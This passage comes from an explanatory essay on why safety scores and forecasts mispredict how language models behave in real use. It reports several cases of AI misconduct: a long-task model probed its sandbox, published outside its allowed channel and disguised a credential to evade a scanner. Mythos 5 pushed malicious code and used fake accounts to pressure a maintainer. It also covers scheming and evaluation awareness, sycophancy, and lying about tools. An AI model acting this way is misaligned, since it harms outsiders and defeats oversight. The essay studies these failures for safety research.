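| Less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |
| All | 27 | 20 (74%) | 16 (59%) |

The simulation was right for 92% of the larger changes, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. When Williams and colleagues included the 11 kinds of misbehaviour that the difficult prompts do not cover, the simulation was right for 84% of the larger changes.

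The figures of 92% and 54% are based on only 13 comparisons, from seven kinds of misbehaviour. Three of the difficult prompts' six errors were ties on extremism, because every version had a failure rate of zero on those prompts. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten comparisons and the difficult prompts in seven of ten. Even if the 13 comparisons were independent, a result of 54% would be compatible with a true accuracy from about 29% to 77%. They are not independent, so the uncertainty is greater. The evidence favours the simulation, but it doesn't show that difficult prompts are worthless for ranking.

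If the tests' true accuracy is near 54%, a developer who picks the version with the better score will do little better than by tossing a coin. For example, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe answers to difficult prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate of helping with violent crime in real use fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the test score again got worse while the real rate fell by more than a third. In both cases, a developer who relied on the test would have kept the older version, which misbehaved more often in real use.

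This may be because OpenAI chose prompts that earlier models had failed on, so the test measures how well a new model handles known problems. A training method can make a model worse on those prompts but better in the many ordinary conversations where most misbehaviour occurs. The test's error then varies with the training method, which can reverse the ranking of methods.

The earlier calculation favouring hard tests assumed a correlation of 0.57 with the true rate. If the 27 comparisons were random pairs, an accuracy of 59% would correspond to a correlation of only about 0.3. However, OpenAI also uses difficult prompts to see how a model responds to severe or hostile requests that are too rare to appear in a sample of ordinary use. A version that handles these requests better may be safer against a determined attacker even if it misbehaves more often with everyone else.

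### How close the forecasts came

Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 1 to 2 counts the same as a rise from 100 to 200. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 7 per 100,000.

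The correlation is less impressive than it looks because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4 presented invented facts as true in 322 of every 100,000 replies but produced extremist content in only about five. Any predictions that reflect this difference will correlate highly with the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that nothing would change. The correlation between predicted and actual *changes* is more useful for ranking versions, and it was about 0.6 in the 27 comparisons.

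Overall, the simulation did not predict better than an assumption of no change. It came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, but its average error on the preregistered measure was slightly larger. That measure penalises a forecast more heavily the less probable it makes the observed count, so errors on common kinds of misbehaviour can dominate the average. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, per 100,000 replies.

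| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, but its forecast for invented facts was less than half the real rate. Its forecasts were closer to the real rate than an assumption of no change in eight of the 11 cases where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only three of the nine cases where it changed less.

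OpenAI emphasises the larger changes because they matter most for a release decision. But nobody knows beforehand which rates will change, and assuming no change will inevitably give poor predictions for cases that researchers select because the rate changed. Still, developers can never use that assumption to judge which of two versions is better, so it cannot replace the simulation for that purpose.

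### The miss on calculator hacking

In *calculator hacking*, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, a model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues found that an automated search through the simulated conversations would have caught this before GPT-5.1 was released. They know of no other significant new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations across these releases, so the result is encouraging but limited evidence that the method can find new faults.

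For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given a much closer prediction.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 reply again to openings from its own real conversations. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference came from the simulated environment, such as a tool that responded differently. Differences in the environment caused most of the largest errors. If the simulation had copied the real environment perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what people asked ChatGPT mattered less. This is good news for the method, because a company can improve its simulated environment but can't control what users will ask. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference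 between the simulation software and the software that serves ChatGPT, which they have since corrected.

Agents that edit files and send requests over a network are harder to simulate. A single task can involve hundreds of such actions, and letting an unreleased model perform them on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' coding sessions. A third model then tried to tell the real sessions from the simulated ones. At first, this third model mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model had access to the original session, the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

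### Repeating the test with public conversations

Only OpenAI has ChatGPT's private records. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether outsiders could use the same method. They replaced the records with about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, simulated five OpenAI models, and compared the results with rates from real use.

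The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models separately on each kind of misbehaviour, the predicted and real rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.57. In a similar test with three of the models, Williams and colleagues used WildChat to identify the better of two models and were right 63.9% of the time. Outsiders can therefore learn a modest amount about which model misbehaves less, even from old conversations.

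The prediction errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour as for the others. These six mostly involve tools and longer tasks, such as when a model claims to have finished work that it had not done. WildChat has few conversations of this kind. In about two thirds of the WildChat conversations that Sheahan and Carroll used, the user wrote only one or two messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

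Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. They compared the ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations meant to provoke serious misbehaviour such as deception or undermining oversight. The two methods ordered 53 of 55 pairs of models the same way.

Rankings from ordinary chats and deliberate provocations agree surprisingly well. One explanation is that models which behave better in everyday conversations also behave better when the stakes are high. The other is that Petri's overall score mostly reflects everyday faults, such as making things up or refusing at the wrong times. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which is correct. If the second is, the agreement is weak evidence about deception or sabotage. Sheahan and Carroll had no real-use rates for other companies' models, so they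 could not check either ranking against behaviour after release.

### Models that recognise tests

Simulated conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests. This recognition, called *evaluation awareness*, may change how the model behaves. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It identified 98.9% to 100% of the conventional tests, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions, but labelled only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests.

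Like other errors, evaluation awareness can change a ranking only if it affects one model more than another. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports how often two Anthropic models cheated on a task designed to tempt them. Adding a sentence that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 cheated less either way, but the sentence widened the gap from less than twofold to more than sevenfold. A hypothetical third model that cheated 20% of the time in both conditions would look worse than Fable 5.2 with the sentence and better without it. These results are tentative, since they come from a few days' work on one task.

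A model's belief about a test's purpose may affect its behaviour more than whether it recognises that it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models acted when they met a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose or a false one shifted its score substantially, in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning.

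A developer who compares two models on such a test may therefore be partly comparing how well each one predicts what the testers want. These results also show that a test can make a model look less safe than it is, although people usually worry about the opposite.

### Training against covert actions

Evaluation awareness is hardest to deal with when a safety method increases it. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to consider written rules against covert actions before it acted. Covert actions include secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But in its reasoning, the trained model also mentioned more often that it was being tested.

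Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that covert actions became more common when the researchers removed awareness of being evaluated, and less common when they added it. The researchers could not rule out that this awareness caused part of the fall in covert actions from 13% to 0.4%, and they did not establish how much.

Test awareness alone could explain the whole fall in covert actions from 13% to 0.4% only if the model learned to recognise about 97% of the tests it had previously failed to recognise (1 − 0.4/13). This assumes that the training only made the model better at recognising tests, and that the model never acted covertly once it recognised one.

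Models mention being tested much less often than that. GPT-5.2 did so in 1.2% of cases in one group of alignment tests that Williams and colleagues used, and in 26.8% in the other. If o3 recognised tests about as often and always said so in its reasoning, the training must have done more than improve its recognition of tests. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. GPT-5.2 identified nearly every conventional test when the researchers asked, so a model's failure to mention a test is weak evidence that it is unaware of being tested.

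A model's awareness of being tested can also rise without safety training. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), researchers from OpenAI and Apollo examined an earlier stage of o3's training that was meant only to improve its capabilities. During this stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. Two versions of a model can therefore differ in awareness because one has had more capabilities training.

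The same researchers describe a test that gave o3 a reason to falsify a log. Late in its capabilities training, the model misbehaved in 95.2% of cases and reasoned about how graders or overseers might react in 54.9%. By its release, these figures had fallen to 0.7% and 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may still have been thinking about its overseers without writing this down. The researchers are working on ways to distinguish these two explanations.

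### Harms too rare to appear in a test

Deployment simulation can only find failures that occur in the sampled conversations. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but a service with hundreds of millions of users would still produce it regularly.

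Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* describes a way to extrapolate from smaller tests. A prompt that gets a safe answer today may get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt, so the researchers first estimate each prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer. They then look at the riskiest prompt in samples of different sizes. The larger the sample, the riskier its worst prompt tends to be. If p(n) is the probability for the worst of n prompts, the researchers found a pattern of roughly this form:

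−log p(n) ≈ a × n^(−b),

where a and b are constants that they estimate from the small test. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces a harmful answer one time in a million, so that −log₁₀ p is 6. If this falls by a quarter, to 4.5, for 1,000 prompts, it should fall by another quarter with each further tenfold increase. For 100,000 prompts it would be about 2.5, so the worst prompt would produce a harmful answer about once in 340 attempts.

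The researchers tested such forecasts on requests for dangerous information, in some cases extrapolating from 900 prompts to 90,000. Of these forecasts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true risk. They also forecast the highest risk that a model would choose a misaligned option, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for simpler methods.

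Anthropic also reports that the forecasts identified the best model 79% of the time when the choice mattered, but these models were being chosen to write attacks. With a fixed budget, a tester can use a small model to write many attacks or a larger one to write fewer but better attacks, and the forecasts helped decide between them. Nobody has shown that the forecasts can identify the safer of two models for release, which would be harder if rare harms change as little between versions as common ones do. In OpenAI's 27 comparisons, the real rate changed by more than a factor of four only twice, so a tenfold error could easily reverse the order unless both forecasts were wrong in the same direction. The method was also tested at 90,000 prompts, far fewer than the billions of queries a model may answer each day.

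Williams and colleagues suggest another approach for future simulations, which is to include extra conversations of the kinds most likely to go wrong and then correct for the excess. If a sample contained ten times the normal share of conversations about weapons, each failure among them would count as a tenth of a failure. This saves a lot of computing but only helps with kinds of conversation the researchers already suspect will go wrong.

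Neither approach covers failures that arise because a new model can do things its predecessors could not. OpenAI had this problem with a model built for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* explains that the company paused internal use of the model after seeing failures that the existing tests had not captured.

### OpenAI's combined approach and the outside review

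OpenAI now combines evidence from fixed tests, observation during training and use, and adversarial audits, which deliberately try to make the model misbehave (*How we measure alignment*, December 2026). Deployment simulation belongs to the second group. OpenAI acknowledges that each approach falls short, and its work on simulation gives the main reasons. Fixed tests miss faults that nobody thought to look for, and models often recognise them as tests. Observation and simulation miss failures too rare to appear in the sample, and they partly depend on models revealing their intentions in their written reasoning. Adversarial audits can uncover rare and severe failures but give little evidence of how often these will happen in use.

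Combining the approaches covers some of these gaps. Simulation can find everyday faults that the fixed tests omit, and audits can look for the rare ones that simulation misses. But all three methods might miss a model that recognises tests and keeps its intentions out of its written reasoning.

So far, the evidence on how well OpenAI's tests predict real behaviour comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an outside review of the company's alignment tests. The nonprofit research lab will examine how well selected tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded). The six-week review was due to begin in early December 2026, and Transluce has not yet reported results.

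Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and controls what its report says, but OpenAI can remove confidential information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. The agreed access includes a few models with their complete reasoning, transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and safety documents, but does not list records of ordinary users' conversations. Transluce can judge whether the tests are well designed, but without more access it probably can't repeat the comparison between forecasts and real use. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

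Apollo, the evaluation organisation METR and the interpretability company Goodfire will also work inside OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of reviewers but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. METR's review may reveal the most about what the tests miss, because METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors did not catch.

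## Scores that made models look safer than they were

OpenAI's forecasts were usually wrong by a modest factor, and the company published its errors. In the five cases below, people used a score to judge a model or a method and learned only later what the score had missed. Some scores ranked the options in the wrong order, while others were wrong only about the size of a difference.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

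In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's review.

The review relied largely on results from fixed tests and an A/B test. The fixed tests covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and OpenAI treated the results as a proxy for how useful the model would be. In the A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version while OpenAI tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of replies and their usage patterns.

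A new version of GPT‑4o generally did well on fixed tests, and users in a trial seemed to like it. But it was noticeably more sycophantic than the old version. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI has experienced staff chat with each new model before release, and some of them said that this one felt slightly off. None of them formally flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. The company also had no release test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. It gave the good scores more weight than the testers' vague unease and released the model. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday, early use had made the problem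 clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

The scores wrongly ranked the new version above the old one, which was safer. The A/B test may still have measured users' preferences accurately, because people sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. If so, testing ten times as many users would have reduced the margin of error without correcting the ranking.

OpenAI had also tested the parts of the update separately, including a new training signal based on users' ratings, and each had looked beneficial. The company's early assessment was that the changes may have tipped the model into sycophancy only when combined. A score can therefore rank individual changes correctly without predicting their combined effect.

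OpenAI has since promised to block a launch based on testers' impressions, even when the A/B results look good. That seems sensible after this episode, but one correct warning is little evidence of how reliable such impressions are. OpenAI had by then released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but it does not report how often testers felt uneasy about a version that turned out to be fine.

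### Attack success rates

An *attack success rate* is the share of forbidden requests that testers get a model to answer. Researchers use it to judge how well a model resists misuse and which attack methods work best. Errors in the rate can make a model look safer or less safe than it is.

Early graders often counted any reply that was not a refusal as a successful attack, so nonsense or a few vague generalities scored the same as working instructions. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, compared existing graders with human judgments and found that the graders greatly overstated how well attacks worked. One reason was that attacks which got past a model's safety training also tended to make its answers less competent. The graders' error therefore varied between attacks, and a researcher looking for the most dangerous attack could have picked one that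 produced little of use. Their own grader rates how much useful information a reply contains.

A better grader doesn't make rates from different studies comparable. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing rates is meaningful only if the quantities they estimate make sense to compare and the estimates are valid.

In one published comparison, one attack method scored 89% and another scored 31% against the same model. The researchers judged one answer per request for the lower-scoring method. For the higher-scoring method, they generated 392 answers per request, had a program choose the most promising one, and judged that. A model that gives a forbidden answer 1% of the time has a 98% chance of giving it at least once in 392 tries (1 − 0.99³⁹²), so much of the higher-scoring method's lead may have come from the extra tries.

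Chouldechova and colleagues tested what repetition can achieve without an attack method. They took 160 requests from an earlier study and put each one, unaltered, 50 times to Llama 2 7B, one of the safest models in that study. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests, compared with the 31% the earlier study had reported for a single try. The gap is only approximate because the two studies used different graders and the repeated tries used a more random setting. Even so, the single-try rate made the model look much safer than it would be against someone who keeps asking.

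Allowing more tries per request can also reverse which model looks safer. Suppose model X always answers 20% of forbidden requests and never answers the rest, while model Y has a 1% chance of answering any forbidden request on each try. With one try per request, the attack success rate is 20% for X and 1% for Y. With 392 tries, it is still 20% for X but 98% for Y. Which model is safer depends on whether attackers can try again, and a success rate is hard to interpret unless the study reports how many tries it allowed. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published definitions of the rate were often ambiguous and that the code for computing it was often missing.

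Some of the 160 requests were not harmful. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and answering it would not reasonably count as breaking any provider's rules. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests about political activity and clearly would not for two. They considered the other seven borderline. The earlier study had reported success rates of over 80% in this category as a failure of OpenAI's safeguards, which made the models look less safe than they were.

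The grader can also make one model look safer than another even when it is equally accurate on both. In a constructed example, two systems each give a forbidden answer to half of the requests, and the grader is right about 80% of the answers from each. Yet their expected scores, the shares of answers flagged as harmful, are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the grader catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. With these error rates, the second system's true rate of forbidden answers could be up to 23 percentage points lower than the first's, and it would still get the worse score.

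Something similar has happened with a real model, Claude 2.1. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two graders frequently mistook its distinctive way of responding safely for harm, an error that was rare with other models. Readers could notice this only if studies reported a grader's accuracy separately for each model and attack method, which they seldom do. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments to examine the effect of repeated tries because the data from earlier experiments was not detailed enough.

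### Automated toxicity scores

A few years earlier, researchers had used automated toxicity scores in much the same way. In 2021, they commonly tested a language model by having it continue thousands of text fragments and scoring the results with Perspective API, a Google program that estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic. They treated the average score as a measure of how much offensive text the model would produce.

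In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind tested several ways of lowering a language model's automated toxicity score, such as removing toxic text from the training data or filtering the model's output. Simple combinations of these methods were very effective by that measure.

After strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with the toxicity-scoring program about the texts it still scored as highly toxic. Many of the remaining failures were false alarms, so the score was of little use for improving the models further.

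As models improve, false alarms start to outnumber real cases, as in any test for something rare. The score then barely changes with further progress. Suppose a grader catches 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. Halving a model's toxicity from 0.5% to 0.25% would lower the measured rate only from 2.4% to 2.2%. A small difference in how often the grader misclassifies text from two such models would be enough to reverse their ranking.

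The toxicity score overstated how toxic the detoxified models still were, but it also made them look better than they were because it did not measure what else they had lost. Welbl and colleagues tested how well the models could still predict different kinds of text and found that performance fell most for text about marginalised groups and text in those groups' dialects, such as African-American English. The scoring program tends to rate such text as more toxic, so methods that minimise the score remove harmless examples along with the insults. A model that handles some people's speech worse than others' is flawed even if its toxicity score is low.

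The filtered models were probably less toxic than the original, as the score indicated. But the score could not reliably rank the filtered models, and it did not show whether the reduction in toxicity was worth the drawbacks.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's pre-deployment tests are meant to show whether a model is safe to use, but they missed the failures that led the company to pause its model for long tasks in 2026. That model was capable enough to disprove a well-known conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős.

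In one exercise, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model and post the results only to the company's Slack. The exercise came from a public competition whose rules tell entrants to post on GitHub, and the model followed those rules instead. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access, and then published its results. Earlier models had given up on this step.

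In another case, the model searched for other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised its login credential so that the scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when the whole is not, so checking actions one at a time can miss the problem.

In this case, the share of failures the tests caught depended on the model. Tests designed for shorter tasks missed few failures of this kind in earlier models, because those models usually stopped when they met a barrier. The new model kept trying, and the same tests missed many more. The company found the failures by watching a limited group of staff use the model.

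The new model was clearly worse than its predecessors, at least in its persistence at getting around restrictions. OpenAI published no scores for any of these models, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests ranked them in the wrong order or failed to distinguish them.

OpenAI turned the failures into new tests. It reports that models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in use, but it gives no figures. Most safety tests lack this kind of evidence. The company also added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task. When it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

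Both checks start from failures that people had already seen. OpenAI's difficult prompts for ChatGPT did too, and they poorly predicted which version misbehaved less. Tests built from this model's failures may predict better because they more closely resemble real tasks, but they could miss whatever the next model does differently.

### What a model says and what it does

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the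 maintainer to accept it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

During the attack, the model had described the maintainer as a simulated character, so it may have made an honest mistake. If so, better information should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by recreating the moment just before the model submitted the code, in a simulation without internet access.

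On long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's full history with a summary the model wrote. The researchers inserted up to 16 pieces of information into this summary that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. In some runs, they then asked the model directly whether attacking would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise. In others, they let the model continue the task for up to 50 turns.

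A model's stated judgements are a tempting proxy for its conduct because collecting one reply takes far fewer resources than running a long simulated task. Some safety benchmarks, such as ETHICS, measure only these judgements.

As the researchers added information, Mythos 5's answers improved. After about four edits, it said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But its behavior did not change, and with all 16 edits in place, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack was far more effective, but the model still attacked in three of 25 runs.

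Anyone who had used the answers to choose between versions of the summary would have seen a large improvement where there was none. The answers also only weakly predicted differences between models. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm a real person. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but its answers were similar to those of models that did. The questions still had some value, because Mythos 5 attacked most consistently and was one of the two models that most often answered wrongly.

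The size of the gap depends on how the question is worded. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behavior in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

One likely reason for the gap is that a question prompts the model to consider something it may never consider during the task. In the runs where models attacked, their written reasoning mentioned possible harm only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers suggest that safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they don't know enough about Anthropic's training to check this.

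The researchers also found signs of what they call motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. All 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the researchers listed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. When asked, the model gave this answer more often as an attack went on, even though an AI grader judged that the new evidence pointed the other way in 18 of 25 runs. The model's answer therefore depends on when someone asks. Faulty reasoning can also mislead software that monitors a model's reasoning. In a related incident, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged the model, because the model's reasoning made the attack look legitimate.

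Measuring behavior directly is better, but it can also mislead. In a second experiment, the researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
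| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect scores, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it saw no workable way to attack. In the recreated incident, where the attack was already under way, GPT-5.5 often continued it and Opus 5.5 never did. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's inclinations might do much worse on the same test. The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because the model ran out of working memory before finishing 153 of its 200 runs.

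The two ends of the table are not fully comparable, because the newer Anthropic models suspected they were in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5 did, and GPT-6 Astra usually wrote in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated. The evidence comes from hacking exercises, and the researchers don't claim that the gap between answers and conduct is as large elsewhere. But the gap here is large enough that asking a model what it thinks of an act should not replace testing whether it will commit the act.

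### Types of error

The cases differ in where the error entered and in what it did to the order of the options.

| Case | Source of the error | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | No test covered flattery, and users' approval may have rewarded it | Reversed |
| Attack success rates | Graders misjudged some methods and models more than others, and studies allowed different numbers of tries | Unreliable, and sometimes reversible by the number of tries alone |
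| Toxicity scores | False alarms outweighed real toxicity at low levels, and the score ignored lost speech | Probably right for large reductions, unreliable among low-scoring models |
| Long-running model | Tests built for shorter tasks did not capture the failures | Unknown, because OpenAI published no scores |
| Stated judgement | Answering a question differs from carrying out a task | False improvement between situations, and little separation between most models |

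A larger sample would not have corrected any of these errors. Human ratings can expose a grader's errors, and researchers can agree in advance on an equal number of tries. Omissions are harder to find because the scores don't reveal them. In three of the five cases, the problem came to light only when a model did something wrong outside its tests or beyond their intended limits. Who was affected then depended on who encountered the model first. The long-running model mainly affected a small group of monitored staff, GPT-4o affected everyone using ChatGPT that weekend, and Mythos 5 affected a software maintainer who had no part in the test.

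## Scores that misled research on safety methods

Researchers also use scores to compare the tools of safety research, such as methods for reading a model's internal activity or finding its hidden flaws. A misleading score can waste years of work, because researchers keep refining whichever version scored best. For the four kinds of tool below, researchers have compared a score that is easy to obtain with a measure closer to real use.

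### Sparse autoencoders

A language model turns the text it is reading into long lists of numbers, called activations. These are hard to interpret because a single number often responds to several unrelated concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to split the activations into simpler parts, called latents, each of which ideally stands for one concept, such as legal terminology. If x is the list of activations, the basic version computes

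h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂h + b₂.

Here h lists the strength of each latent, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. There are usually many more latents than activations, but only a few should be active at a time. The output x̂ approximates x using those few. Training adjusts the weights W and b to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁, which penalises both poor reconstruction and heavy use of latents. Safety researchers hope the latents will help them notice deception or harmful intent.

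Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model to check the latents against. Researchers have therefore mostly compared autoencoders by how well they reconstruct the activations with a given number of active latents. One common score, the *loss recovered*, puts x̂ in place of x inside the model and measures how well the model still predicts the next word:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀).

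H is the model's normal prediction error, H* is its error when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activations, and H₀ is its error when zeros replace them. If these are 2.0, 2.2 and 8.0, the autoencoder scores 0.97.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) explains why a sparse autoencoder can score well on reconstruction and sparsity without having useful latents. An enormous autoencoder could have a separate latent for every pattern of activations. It would reconstruct every pattern perfectly with one active latent at a time, but its latents would explain nothing.

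Rewarding sparsity can cause a fault called *feature absorption*. Every pig is a mammal, so an autoencoder with separate latents for "pig" and "mammal" must activate both for an input about pigs. It can instead learn latents for "pig" and "mammal except pigs", and then it needs to activate only one. Anyone using the second latent to detect mammals would miss pigs.

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 autoencoders of seven designs and ran them through eight tests, most of which were meant to measure more directly what researchers want from the latents. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow concepts together, ranked fifth of seven on loss recovered when fewer than 100 latents were active, but it did best on five of the eight tests in the range of sparsity that researchers normally use. Larger autoencoders reconstructed their inputs better, but in most designs they separated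 concepts less cleanly.

Reconstruction scores did help expose one weak design. The original ReLU version came last on loss recovered, and every other design also beat it on four of the other tests. The score was therefore more useful for rejecting an old design than for choosing among the newer ones.

### Checking the new tests against known answers

The SAEBench tests are proxies too. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked three of them on artificial activations he had built from 16,384 known features. He trained 35 autoencoders on these activations, so he could see how closely each one matched the true features.

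*Sparse probing*, which measures how accurately a simple classifier can recognise a concept from only a few latents, did fairly well. On tasks involving features the autoencoders could be expected to learn, its rank correlation with how well the latents matched the true features was between 0.48 and 0.87, depending on the version of the test.

*Spurious correlation removal* did much worse. It starts with a biased classifier, such as one trained on data in which every doctor is male, then switches off the latents most closely linked to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Its scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the true match when ten latents were switched off, but −0.64 when 500 were. Even with ten, a perfect autoencoder that Chanin built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Scores on another test, *targeted probe perturbation*, had a correlation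 of about zero with the true match when ten latents were switched off. When 50 or more were switched off in autoencoders for a real language model, the scores on this test fell as training went on.

Chanin advises against using either of these tests. Two of Matryoshka's five wins came from them, so the evidence for that design is weaker than it first looked, although it still did best on the other three tests.

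Chanin also compared four very similar Matryoshka autoencoders, training each one three times from different random starting points. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the four versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the others, a different version scored best in each set of training runs. Researchers thus have to choose between a precise measure of reconstruction and noisy measures of properties they care more about. Most published improvements to autoencoders are small changes of this kind, so some of the reported gains may be due to chance.

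### Random controls

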